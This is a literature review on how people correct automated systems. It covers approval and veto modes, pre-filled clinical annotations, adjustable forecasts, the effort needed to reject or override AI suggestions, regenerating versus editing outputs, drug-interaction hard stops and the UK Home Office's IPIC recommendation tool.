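Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had twelve people control one, two or four simulated unmanned aircraft under manual control, in approval mode and in veto mode. Some had a decision aid that was always right, and others had one that was right 95 per cent of the time. Approval mode had some performance advantages over both others. The experiment measured how efficiently people completed the mission and how many of the aid's mistakes they detected, so it supports using approval mode to get better results but provides little evidence about the form of correction.

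*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual, partial and full automation of a simulated attack. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target, and the pilot kept final control over releasing the weapon. Pilots steered less accurately in manual mode than in either automated mode. On a separate measure of monitoring, they responded faster under partial automation than under full automation. This fits the idea that people stay more alert when they still have a decision to make, although responding quickly on a monitoring task is not the same as correcting the system.

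In veto mode, people must also decide when to intervene, a choice that approval mode largely avoids. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied plans to let aircraft choose more of their own flight paths, with air traffic controllers stepping in only for exceptions. They taught working controllers, pilots and dispatchers the rules of this future system and examined how these participants would manage it. They call the choice of when to intervene a dilemma in their title. A controller who objects early may divert an aircraft that would have been safe, while one who waits to be sure has less time to fix the problem. Timing might therefore change the correction itself, from a small course change if the controller acts early to an emergency turn if the controller acts late.

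### Clinical notes with annotations already filled in

People can correct a partly completed document in more ways than they can correct an alarm. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) asked 18 people with clinical training (four medical school graduates and 14 third- or fourth-year medical students) to annotate hospital notes. An annotator marks a term in the text, such as "carbo", and links it to the right entry, in this case the drug carboplatin, in a medical vocabulary of more than 400,000 entries.

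In the first stage, annotators marked the terms by hand. For most terms, the software then listed ten possible entries, and annotators could choose one or search the whole vocabulary. When the right entry was on the list, they searched only 17 per cent of the time. They searched more than 80 per cent of the time for terms that the software regularly got wrong, so they had learned which terms it handled poorly.

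For one group, the researchers also removed the right entry from the list for some terms that the software would normally have handled. For those terms, this group searched 73 per cent of the time and annotated 53 per cent correctly, compared with 76 per cent annotated correctly in the other groups. Some people settled for a related entry or concluded that the vocabulary lacked the right one. They seem to have judged the chance of an error from the kind of term as well as from the list. This usually works, but it can lead people to miss errors where the software has been reliable.

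The second stage raised the level of automation for most participants by having the software mark terms and fill in their entries before the annotator opened the note. She could accept an annotation with one click, change its entry, delete it, or add an annotation that the software had missed. Changing an entry is a direct edit, and deleting an annotation is a rejection. Levy and colleagues had an independent set of correct annotations, so they could see what form each correction took and whether it was right.

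Annotators accepted over 99 per cent of the suggestions that were entirely correct. When the software had marked the right term but given it the wrong entry, the median annotator left 17 per cent of the errors unchanged. One annotator accepted 8 per cent of the wrong entries and another 58 per cent, and this variation had no clear connection with skill at the task. Warning flags on low-confidence entries made no noticeable difference.

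Five of the annotators also saw marks on text that should not have had any, such as the word "sister", and kept a third of them. These errors were of a different kind from the wrong diagnoses, so the result does not show that people are less willing to reject than to edit. An unnecessary mark may look harmless, unlike a wrong diagnosis, which is plainly an error.

The most useful result is that annotators who saw suggestions marked fewer of the terms that the software had left unmarked. Among the less obvious of these terms, the median annotator with suggestions marked 58 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the median annotator without them. Relative to their own first-stage results, the results of annotators with suggestions fell by an average of 12 per cent, while those of annotators without them rose by 4 per cent. Both groups added annotations in the same way, and adding one took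 about as long as before. As in Skitka's first study, people with automated help made fewer corrections of a kind that was equally available and equally easy to make without it.

The annotators did not notice the change. In the exit survey, they all said the suggestions had made it easier to annotate the remaining text. One annotator whose share had dropped from 63 to 37 per cent reported double-checking for unannotated parts. In screen recordings, some of the fastest annotators dealt with all the suggestions first and then went back to scan the rest of the note, which may be one cause of the change.

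Levy and colleagues describe this as a loss of initiative. It is also the closest these experiments come to showing a behavioural change in the form of correction. People still changed and deleted the software's annotations, but they added fewer of the ones it had missed. The evidence is thin, since only three people worked without suggestions in the second stage, and nothing was at stake if an annotation was wrong. But the study compared people with their own earlier work, so a difference in ability between the groups is unlikely to explain the result.

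### Which experiments recorded the form

Qasemzadeh and Levy and colleagues logged different forms of correction separately. The other experiments measured detection, speed or the quality of the result. The table lists the main experiments and the corrections participants could make.

| Experiment | What varied | How people could correct the system | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
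| Qasemzadeh | Manual, assistance and execution modes | Different buttons in each mode | Form and number of corrections, but not whether they were right |
| Skitka, first study | Aid or no aid | Follow the gauges and map instead of the aid | Errors missed and wrong instructions followed |
| Sarter and Schroeder | Status display, command display or neither | Fly differently from the advice | Handling of the icing |
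| Olson and Sarter | Type of conflict, time pressure and display, always in approval mode | Disallow the action or intervene | Detection of conflicts |
| Levy and colleagues, second stage | Annotations filled in or not | Change, delete or add an annotation | Form of corrections and whether they were right |

None of these experiments varied the level of automation and the available forms of correction independently, as the four-group design in the previous section would. Qasemzadeh changed both at once. The Skitka and Levy studies come closest to isolating the level, because the actions for dealing with an omission were the same in both groups of each study. They found fewer corrections with more automation, as expected if people notice fewer errors. But they don't show whether a person who has noticed an error will edit the output, reject it or ask for another.

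### The lumberjack effect

Most of these experiments are small, so it makes sense to pool them. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a 2014 meta-analysis that three of them co-wrote, which pooled 18 experiments. DOA stands for degree of automation, which rises when a system automates later stages of a task or has a higher level of automation within a stage. The lumberjack effect, named for the idea that taller trees fall harder, is the prediction that more automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails.

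The 18 experiments used very different tasks and measures, so the meta-analysis compared rankings instead of scores. Within each experiment, it ranked the versions of the system by degree of automation and then by how well people performed with them. Versions without a statistically significant difference in performance received tied ranks. Kendall's tau measures how well the two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the opposite order. A drawback is that if an experiment compared two versions and found a significant difference, its tau is 1 or −1 no matter how large the difference was.

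While the automation worked, performance improved with the degree of automation, with an average tau of 0.51 across 16 experiments. After a failure, performance was on average worse with more automation, with a tau of −0.34 across nine experiments. Five of those nine showed worse performance, and the other four showed little effect or a mild improvement. As automation increased, people also became less aware of the situation (−0.29), and their workload fell somewhat (−0.24).

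The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments that went from automating analysis to automating decisions, the same step as from a status display to a command display. The average tau for performance after a failure was about −0.9, but judging by the individual results, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure. The finding fits what Sarter and Schroeder saw with icing, but it is too little evidence to establish a sharp boundary between analysis and decision.

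The average of −0.34 measures how well people did the job by hand after the automation broke down completely and forced them to take over. It does not cover cases where the automation keeps running but produces a wrong answer, which people have to notice and decide how to handle. The meta-analysis counted omission and commission errors as signs of poor situation awareness, so they contribute to the average of −0.29. It does not distinguish between edits, rejections and interruptions.

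Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the same predictions on licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with one of three degrees of support from procedure software. Contrary to the prediction, their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation. The expected effects on workload and performance after a failure did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

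Wickens and colleagues raise five objections to this experiment. The most serious is that the faults were in the plant, such as a valve that did not close, while the software that supported the crew kept working. Good support should help a crew deal with a broken valve, so there was no reason to expect more automation to make matters worse. A proper test would have had the software suggest a wrong step or become unavailable in the middle of a procedure.

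They also criticise the measure of situation awareness, because operators were asked how important various readings were in the current state of the plant, not what the readings were. An operator could know that a valve's position matters and be wrong about whether it is open. This weakens the most surprising result, that measured awareness went up. Their point about sample size doesn't weaken it, because eight crews may be too few to reveal a drop in performance, but a small sample doesn't explain the rise in measured awareness.

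One of the two remaining objections is that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it tested only half of the trade-off. The other is that Jamieson and Skraaning gave too little weight to the operators' own ratings, which showed more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation. Those ratings deserve some weight, but the annotators in Levy and colleagues' experiment were wrong about their own thoroughness, and self-reports are a poor substitute for performance after a real software error.

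Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that their meta-analysis included few studies of professionals in realistic settings, and they consider its relevance to complex workplaces an open question. The plant experiment is the most realistic in this group, but it provides little evidence about corrections because the procedure software reportedly never made a mistake for the crews to correct.

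## Experiments that change how a recommendation can be corrected

In Qasemzadeh's exam registration experiment, the level of automation and the available forms of correction changed together, so either could explain why people behaved differently. Other researchers kept the task and the system much the same and changed how people could correct the system. Some varied whether people were allowed to change a recommendation or how much effort a correction took, and others compared editing by hand with asking the software to try again.

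In these experiments, permission to correct a recommendation is the hardest factor to separate from the level of automation. If nobody can change a forecast, the software has in effect made the decision, so letting people adjust the forecast also lowers the level of automation. Experiments that vary the effort needed to make a correction avoid this problem, because the software does the same share of the work whether a correction takes one click or ten.

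### Forecasts that people can adjust

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to choose a human forecaster over a statistical algorithm even when the algorithm is more accurate. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term and found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. Most participants chose the algorithm when they knew nothing about its performance, but they were much less likely to choose it after seeing it make mistakes, even if they had also seen it beat the human.

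Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would accept an imperfect algorithm if they could correct it. In the first of three studies, 288 people predicted how 20 real American high school students had ranked on a maths test, from nine facts about each student. They could get help from a statistical model that used the same nine facts. The researchers told everyone that the model was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average, and paid a bonus of up to $5 for accuracy. They assigned people to four groups:

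- The "can't change" group had to use all 20 of the model's forecasts as they stood, or none of them.
- The "adjust by 10" group could move each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles if they chose to use it.
- The "change 10" group could replace 10 of the model's 20 forecasts with their own if they chose to use it.
- The "use freely" group had no such choice to make. They saw every forecast and could enter any number they liked.

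People chose the model considerably more often when they could modify its forecasts, even within tight limits, and their predictions were more accurate as a result. In the second study, the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference to how many people chose the model. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people want some control over a forecast but don't particularly want more. In the third study, people who could modify the forecasts were more satisfied, had a higher opinion of the algorithm, and were more likely to choose an algorithm again. People whose adjustments were limited were about as satisfied as people who could adjust freely, and they made better forecasts in the long run.

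Someone in the "can't change" group who expected the model to be badly wrong about three or four students could correct those forecasts only by rejecting all 20. If she could have overridden a few, she might have kept the rest. The experiment is good evidence that people use a larger correction when a designer removes a smaller one. But the participants knew the model's error rate and had to decide before they saw any of the 20 forecasts. Someone who has noticed a particular mistake may behave differently.

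In a supplementary study, people were also more willing to use an earlier participant's forecasts when they could modify them, so the preference isn't specific to algorithms. Dietvorst and colleagues think this is because participants expected both the algorithm and the person to make mistakes.

### Delegating to an algorithm or to another person

Dietvorst's participants chose between the model and their own judgement, so some may have rejected the model because they overrated themselves. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, removed this possibility by offering a choice between the model's estimate and one from a person in the United States who had done the task earlier. Their 292 participants, mostly students at ETH Zurich, did the same task with the same model as Dietvorst's. Sele and Chugunova told participants that both sources were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles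 on average, and picked the estimates so that the two for a given student never differed by more than two percentiles.

In this experiment, 108 people were randomly assigned to full delegation, in which the estimate automatically became their prediction. The other 184 could submit the estimate or change it to any number. Everyone chose a source before each block of five students.

Under full delegation, people chose the algorithm 66 per cent of the time. When they could adjust the estimate, they chose it 7 percentage points more often (*p* = 0.01). Letting people adjust the estimate therefore increased use of the algorithm, as in the earlier experiments, although these participants were not averse to it to begin with. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, had already challenged the idea that people generally distrust algorithms. In one of their experiments, according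 to Sele and Chugunova, 88 per cent of participants preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's, perhaps because the algorithm was almost perfect.

Chugunova and Sele (2020) reviewed 118 experiments in *We and It* and suggested that these results conflict less than they seem to. People appear willing to rely on an algorithm's support, sometimes too much, as long as they keep the final decision, but reluctant to hand that decision over. The 7-point increase fits this account, but the 66 per cent figure doesn't test it, because people in the delegation group gave up the decision whichever source they chose.

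On the whole, the people who could adjust the estimates made them less accurate. They adjusted estimates with large errors less often, and by smaller amounts, than estimates with small errors. They also stayed closer to the algorithm's estimates than to the human ones, although the two were nearly identical. About 40 per cent of the time, Sele and Chugunova gave participants in this group the source they had not chosen, so this difference did not arise simply because people who like algorithms had chosen the algorithm.

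Participants adjusted the estimates poorly partly because nothing on the screen showed which ones were wrong. Skitka's students could compare the automated aid with a gauge that was always right, but here the participant and the model had the same nine facts. If a student whose profile suggested an average score did brilliantly, the model's estimate would be far off but still look sensible. Participants also got no feedback while they worked, and many were judging students from a school system they didn't know.

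This would explain why people failed to find the large errors, but not why they adjusted them less than the small ones. Everyone saw the same 20 profiles in the same order, so the pattern could depend on a few unusual students, or on some of the worst estimates appearing late, when people were tired. The pattern needs testing with other profiles before anyone treats it as a general rule about human oversight.

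### How acceptance can rise while accuracy falls

Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more accurate when they could adjust an algorithm's forecasts, while Sele and Chugunova found that the adjustments reduced accuracy. Both findings can be true because the effect depends on what people would have used instead of the algorithm.

Let *u* be the share of people who use the algorithm, *A* its average error, *H* the average error of the alternative, and *d* the error that people add by adjusting the algorithm's forecasts. The average error across everyone is

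*u*(*A* + *d*) + (1 − *u*)*H*

Permission to adjust raises *u*, which helps if the algorithm is better than the alternative. It also introduces *d*, which hurts if people adjust badly. If use rises from *u*₀ to *u*₁, permission reduces the average error only when

(*u*₁ − *u*₀)(*H* − *A*) > *u*₁*d*

Suppose letting people adjust the algorithm's recommendations raises its use from 40 to 70 per cent, and their adjustments raise its average error from 17.5 to 18.5 percentiles. All of these figures except the 17.5 are invented.

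| Average error of the alternative | Average error without permission to adjust | With permission |
|---|---|---|
| 22.5, worse than the algorithm | 20.5 | 19.7 |
| 17.5, the same as the algorithm | 17.5 | 18.2 |

In the first row, people's adjustments make the algorithm's forecasts slightly worse, but enough people give up their own, less accurate forecasts to make up for it. Dietvorst and colleagues had this situation in mind. They expected adjustments to do some harm because earlier research had found that people often make algorithmic forecasts worse. In the second row, nobody gains by switching to the algorithm, so any harmful adjustment raises the average error. Sele and Chugunova designed their experiment this way.

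A limit on adjustments works well in this calculation because it keeps *d* small. If people can move each forecast by at most 10 percentiles, they can add at most 10 percentiles to the average error, however badly they judge. The limit would be counterproductive if it stopped people from using the algorithm, but in the second of Dietvorst's studies, the size of the limit hardly affected whether they chose to use it. But a limit of 10 percentiles also prevents people from fully correcting a forecast that is wrong by 40.

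In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, a summary of their experiment on Oxford Law Blogs, Sele and Chugunova suggest that the trade-off will depend on how reliable the system is, how much the person knows about the subject, and whether she can understand the information behind the recommendation. An experienced teacher who had met the students might well have a negative *d*, meaning her adjustments would improve the forecasts.

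People may not notice when their adjustments do harm. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, people who could adjust the estimates rated their confidence in their predictions at an average of 48 out of 100, compared with 41 for those who couldn't. If an organisation asked its staff whether they were happy with an adjustable system, they would probably say it was working well.

### Flagging an error or fixing it

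Correcting a system usually takes longer than accepting its output. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied 2,784 online workers in the United States to test how much a small amount of extra work matters. Participants each saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table appeared below a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and the participant had to judge whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control which were wrong.

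Participants could either accept a suggested figure or correct it. To correct it, some only had to mark the figure as incorrect, which this report calls rejecting, while others also had to type in the right one, which it calls overriding. Beck and colleagues also independently varied whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all incorrect, and whether participants could win a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate tenth, which half of them could. This made eight groups in all. The researchers then measured performance on the remaining seven tables, of which four had a wrong suggestion and three a right one.

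| What varied | Effect on the last seven tables |
|---|---|
| Having to type the right figure | Fewer suggestions flagged, whether wrong or right; accuracy of 68%, compared with 66% without typing |
| First three suggestions all wrong or all right | No meaningful difference |
| Bonus for the most accurate tenth | No meaningful difference |

Beck and colleagues emphasise that people who had to type the right figure let more wrong suggestions through. But these people were slightly more accurate overall (*p* = 0.028), because they flagged fewer correct suggestions. Accuracy was about the same in both groups in a regression that controlled for age, attitudes and several other characteristics.

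In the notation used earlier, *h* is the share of wrong outputs that people correct and *f* the share of right outputs that they change. With four wrong suggestions and three right ones, accuracy is

(4*h* + 3(1 − *f*)) / 7

Both *h* and *f* fell when people had to type. Since accuracy didn't fall, typing must have prevented at least as many needless flags as useful ones. If accuracy really rose by two points, *f* must have fallen by at least 0.14/3, or nearly 5 percentage points. This is a minimum because *f* must fall further to offset any fall in *h*.

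The expected-value rule predicts this kind of result. When a correction takes more effort, it is worth making only if the AI is more likely to be wrong, so people drop the corrections they are least sure about, and many of those are needless. The fall in *f* might also have happened because people have to find the right figure in the table before they can type it, and while looking they may discover that the AI's figure was right. But this extra look shouldn't make people accept more wrong figures, so effort probably explains at least part of the change.

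The effect was small, and Beck and colleagues call it a weak tendency. Making a correction also took little effort, since typing a number takes a few seconds at most and participants spent an average of 48 seconds on each of these seven tables. Beck and colleagues ask whether loan officers would behave similarly if they had to write a justification for rejecting an AI's recommendation. If correcting took that much effort, people might also skip corrections they were fairly sure about, and accuracy could fall.

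Whether a rejection or an override is more useful also depends on what happens next, because a rejection leaves a gap that someone else has to fill, while an override fills it, possibly with another mistake. The accuracy measure counts a wrong figure as caught once someone flags it, regardless of what they enter in its place. If fewer flags are a problem, Beck and colleagues recommend having some people judge the suggestions and others supply the correct figures.

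The kind of error mattered far more than the typing did. People caught 82 per cent of the figures with a wrong digit and about 77 per cent of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of the errors that they had to understand which emissions count to spot, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Being allowed to correct a figure, and having easy controls for doing so, is little help to someone who doesn't know the figure is wrong.

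About 1,230 of the participants had completed a survey on AI and automation a week before. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong suggestions, while sceptics flagged more suggestions, both right and wrong, and were more accurate overall. Kelley and colleagues' survey had linked attitudes to beliefs about how often AI makes mistakes, and here attitudes also predicted what people did. But attitudes can't be assigned at random, so the sceptics may have differed in other ways that made them better at the task. Their advantage also depended on many of the suggestions being wrong. If nearly every suggestion had been right, flagging more of them would mostly have produced needless changes.

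### Editing by hand or asking for another version

In the experiments on forecasts and emissions, the researchers decided which form of correction each group could use. Trinh and colleagues' sketch animation software let people choose the form of correction. It had the same buttons for every proposal, so any pattern in their choices must come from the proposals or the people.

The eight participants saw 16 proposals for grouping pen strokes into objects and 16 for how the objects should move. They corrected one grouping, by hand, and four of the motion plans. They requested new versions only for motion, where a wrong speed or direction is easier to describe in words than to redraw.

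Of the five corrected proposals, participants edited two by hand straight away, had one regenerated twice, and asked for new versions of the other two, which they then edited. Counting only the first action on each proposal gives three redo requests and two direct edits, while counting only the last action before acceptance gives one redo request and four edits. Studies that record one form of correction per output can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same behaviour.

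Trinh and colleagues report that people edited by hand partly to protect the good parts of a proposal, because a new version could lose them. A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose an output has *n* parts and only one is wrong. Regeneration fixes the wrong part with probability *q* and leaves each of the other parts intact with probability *s*. If these chances are independent, the probability that the new version is entirely right is

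*q* × *s*^(*n* − 1)

With invented probabilities of *q* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.98, this is 83 per cent for an output with 5 parts, 61 per cent for one with 20, and 33 per cent for one with 50. The user also has to check the whole new version, since any part of it may have changed. After a direct edit, she only has to check the part she edited and anything that depends on it.

A longer output takes more time to edit, which favours a redo request, but it also has more good parts to lose in a redo, which favours editing. In the stock plan example, a redo request was assumed to recover the same share of the loss whatever the output's length. If that share falls as outputs get longer, people should edit long outputs more often than the example suggests. Trinh and colleagues propose letting users lock the parts they approve of, so that the AI regenerates only the rest. In the model, locking raises *s*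 to 1, and length no longer matters.

Protecting the rest of the output makes less sense when a correction should change other parts too. In the meal records that Liu and colleagues studied, replacing whole milk with almond milk should also change the calories, protein, carbohydrate and fat. Regenerating the record may still alter something the user wanted to keep, so the app let users compare the new record with the original before accepting it.

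In Liu and colleagues' study, 27 of the 30 participants preferred regeneration overall and two preferred editing by hand. The regenerated records were also closer to the reference values for energy, with an average error of 72 kilocalories compared with 103, but there was no clear difference for protein, carbohydrate or fat. However, the study tested the two methods in different apps. Participants edited by hand in MyFitnessPal, a commercial food diary, and regenerated records in the researchers' own prototype, which also suggested likely corrections, so the suggestions or the food database could account for some of the difference. Liu and colleagues say that direct editing may still be useful when people know the exact value they want or need to make a small local change, which is how Trinh and colleagues' participants used it.

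People didn't feel less in control when they did less of the correction themselves. Liu and colleagues' participants gave their control a median rating of 4 out of 5 with regeneration and 3 with manual editing. In the animation study, the medians were 6 out of 7 with AI proposals and 5.5 when people did everything by hand. Along with Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that a small adjustment satisfies people about as well as a large one, this suggests that people's sense of control depends more on being able to influence the result than on how much of the work they do. Their ratings of control are therefore a poor guide to how much they can change.

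Trinh and colleagues' participants corrected 5 of 32 proposals, or 16 per cent. Even if the proposals had been independent, which they weren't, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 32 per cent. Three of the five corrections began with a redo request, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 23 to 88 per cent. Each of the five corrections also came from a different person, so the apparent match between the kind of error and the form of correction could partly reflect personal habits, although the interviews make this less likely. The study does show that people offered both forms use both, sometimes on the same output, and a larger experiment could test the reasons it provides for their choices.

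Liu and colleagues' comparison of clicks is much more reliable because every participant used both methods. No participant with complete records needed more clicks with regeneration than with editing by hand, so 30 people are enough to establish that the prototype took fewer clicks than the commercial app. A larger sample would not show how much of the difference came from the method of correction if everyone still edited by hand first and used different software for each method.

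## Records of overrides in workplaces, clinics and public agencies

Planners, doctors and police officers correct automated systems as part of their jobs, and some of their employers record the corrections. These records come from people whose decisions affect real customers, patients and victims. But nobody planted the errors, so it is often unclear whether the system was wrong when someone overrode it, or right when they did not. The cases below are ordered roughly from forecasts that staff can change freely to border records that officers could not change.

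### Forecasts and stock decisions

In companies that supply goods, software usually forecasts demand for each product, and a planner then adjusts some of the forecasts, supposedly to allow for unusual events such as a customer's holiday closure. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) examined more than 60,000 forecasts in four companies and concluded that planners made too many adjustments. Fildes and Goodwin asked forecasters whether making half as many would change accuracy.

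Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) found in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* that large adjustments tended to make forecasts more accurate, while small ones often made them less accurate. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, and more of them went in the wrong direction, which the researchers attributed to a general bias towards optimism.

An adjustment reduces the error only if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the size of the error. If the software forecasts 400 boxes and customers want 250, the error is 150, so any cut of fewer than 300 boxes helps and every increase makes the forecast worse. Now suppose a planner has no idea whether a forecast is too high or too low, and picks a direction at random. If the software's error is *E* and her adjustment is *a*, the average error afterwards is

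½(|*E* − *a*| + |*E* + *a*|) = max(|*E*|, |*a*|)

A planner who adjusts the software's number by guessing gains no accuracy on average, and makes the number worse whenever the adjustment is bigger than the error. If planners were only guessing, large adjustments would do the most harm. In the companies' records, large adjustments do less harm than small ones, so planners probably know something the software doesn't when they make a large change, and much less when they make a small one. The small changes also fit the expected-value rule, because typing over a number takes seconds and even a slight suspicion of an error can make it seem worth doing.

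Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, worked with a car spare-parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool's stocking decisions. The overrides significantly reduced profits, but merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that a new part has little sales history for software to learn from, while a merchant may know which cars are becoming popular. When a part has sold steadily for years, its sales history probably already reflects most of what the merchant knows.

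Average profit may understate the value of overrides, because some errors are rare but very large. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention an algorithm that tracked competitors' prices until it priced a textbook at $23 million, and another failure that priced thousands of products at a penny and cost small sellers up to £100,000 each. A manager who stopped one such error could make up for many poor overrides, but a field experiment might end before such an error occurred. Some retailers have people monitor software even when it acts by itself. At Zalando, a European online shop, algorithms price the vast majority of products, and managers monitor those prices and can override them, according to Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues.

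### Drug warnings that doctors can dismiss

When a doctor enters a prescription, hospital software can warn her that the drug may interact with another one. Davis (2005), in *Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems*, lists four ways doctors can respond in one such system: proceed with the order, revise it, stop it, or request more laboratory tests. Clinical researchers call proceeding despite the warning an override.

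PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016), a summary on a US patient-safety site, points to extensive research showing that doctors ignore many warnings, especially those they consider unimportant. In *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) studied a Japanese hospital where an override required a password. They were concerned that the number of alerts leads doctors to override important ones too.

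Requiring clinicians to respond to a warning doesn't necessarily make them more likely to heed it. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested warnings about prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with anti-inflammatory painkillers. One group of clinicians had to respond to the warning, and the other saw a standard commercial alert that they could ignore. In both groups, clinicians abandoned the order only about a quarter of the time. Responding takes a few seconds, and a doctor who has just decided on a drug may already have considered the interaction.

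A high dismissal rate can be compatible with good care if most warnings are irrelevant to the patient. Checking this would require someone to review the cases, and research on alerts is generally weak. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 systematic review, found that only 2 of 13 randomised trials concealed upcoming group assignments from the people enrolling participants, and only 12 of 56 before-and-after studies accounted for seasonal changes.

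### When the doctor cannot dismiss the warning

A hard stop is an alert that blocks an order until the doctor does something more than click. In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe a randomised trial that they ran with colleagues at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals. The trial concerned warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which together make bleeding much more likely. Pharmacists already phoned clinicians who prescribed both drugs, but some clinicians went ahead anyway.

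The trial began in August 2006 with 1,971 clinicians, nearly all of them doctors in training. Half continued to get phone calls. For the other half, the software blocked the order for the second drug and displayed a message prohibiting the combination unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. If the clinician stopped the first drug, the second order would go through. To keep both, she had to phone the pharmacy or enter that the antibiotic was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection.

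The researchers counted a response as the desired one if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes.

| | Hard stop | Phone calls |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians whose orders triggered an alert | 55 | 45 |
| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
| Alerts (for the phone group, orders that would have triggered one) | 194 | 148 |
| Not reordered within ten minutes | 57% | 13.5% |

Clinicians reordered the drug after 43 per cent of hard stops, compared with 86.5 per cent of the equivalent orders in the other group, so the hard stop cut reordering by about half. Strom and Schinnar describe the hard-stop group as 88 per cent less likely to reorder. That figure sounds larger than the fall in the rate because it is a reduction in the odds, adjusted for the type of clinician and for repeated alerts to the same person.

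Clinicians could get around an alert without speaking to a pharmacist by typing in pneumonia as the reason, whether or not it was true. They gave that reason for only seven of the 194 alerts, and it may have been true every time. People who lose a simple way to correct a system don't always enter false information instead, at least when a patient's record is involved and they still have another legitimate option.

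The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, but the two groups still differed at the end. Clinicians may have learned how to get the order through, or may have stopped reading a message they had seen before.

The trial stopped early because four patients in the hard-stop group had treatment delayed or missed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient didn't receive it as a preventive treatment. Two others got their warfarin one day and three days late. The medical records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the hospital's ethics board considered them serious enough to end the trial. At the start, the same board had been so confident in the alert that it questioned whether withholding it from the control group was ethical.

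If all four were among the 52 patients whose orders triggered an alert, about 1 in 13 of those patients had a delay or a missed treatment. The ten-minute measure can't detect this kind of harm, because it records the desired response whether a clinician gives up on a drug that the patient needs or realises that the combination is dangerous. Strom and Schinnar also say that finding out how much bleeding the combination caused would require reviewing more records, so it is unclear whether the alert did more good than harm.

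The trial is strong evidence that clinicians' behavior depends on the forms of correction available to them. Similar staff in the same hospitals behaved very differently when a hard stop kept them from proceeding. But the comparison group got phone calls rather than an alert they could dismiss, so some of the difference may come from when and how the warning arrived. The hard stop also raised the level of automation, as a ban on adjusting forecasts does.

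### Immigration recommendations at the UK Home Office

A designer can also keep every button but make one more tedious to use. The UK Home Office has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) that recommends which case an official should look at next and what action to consider. The official accepts or rejects the recommendation, so the tool works in approval mode.

Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes training documents that the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom of information requests. Officials have to explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, and they can change a rejection for longer than an acceptance. EIN, an immigration-law information service, relays a *Guardian* report that a rejection requires a written explanation and ticked boxes. Privacy International fears that officials with a backlog will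 approve recommendations without much thought because approval takes less work.

The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for acceptances or rejections (ICO, *Decision notice*, 2024). It also said that accepting a recommendation doesn't trigger any action, because the official still has to enter the action in the main casework system.

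That last detail complicates the argument about effort. An official who acts on a recommendation has to enter the action in another system, while one who rejects it has to give a reason, and either could take longer. An official could also accept a recommendation and then not enter the action, in which case the log would record an acceptance although she had in effect rejected it. A high acceptance rate would therefore not prove that officials were following the tool.

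Privacy International bases its case on the design of the screen, not on a count of rejections. Having to explain a rejection might deter needless rejections as well as useful ones, as having to type a figure did in Beck and colleagues' experiment. But participants had to find the figure before typing it, whereas a person can write a reason without looking at the case again. A wrong acceptance here could also start enforcement action against somebody.

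The two sides also disagree about what the tool covers. According to Privacy International, the training documents mention bail conditions and deportations. The Home Office says that IPIC only helps decide which case a caseworker should progress, not whether to grant bail or an application. The ICO accepted this explanation when ruling on whether the department could withhold documents, but it did not audit how officials used the tool. The Home Office checks the data and rules every year using a random sample. This could show how often the recommendations are wrong, but to find out whether officials catch the errors, someone would also have to compare the recommendations with the officials' decisions.

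Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* brought the matter before the regulator again in August 2025, this time challenging how the Home Office processes migrants' data. The Open Rights Group has since criticised IPIC and other Home Office tools in a report, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*. The department replied that AI does not replace human decisions.

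### A child-welfare tool with faulty scores

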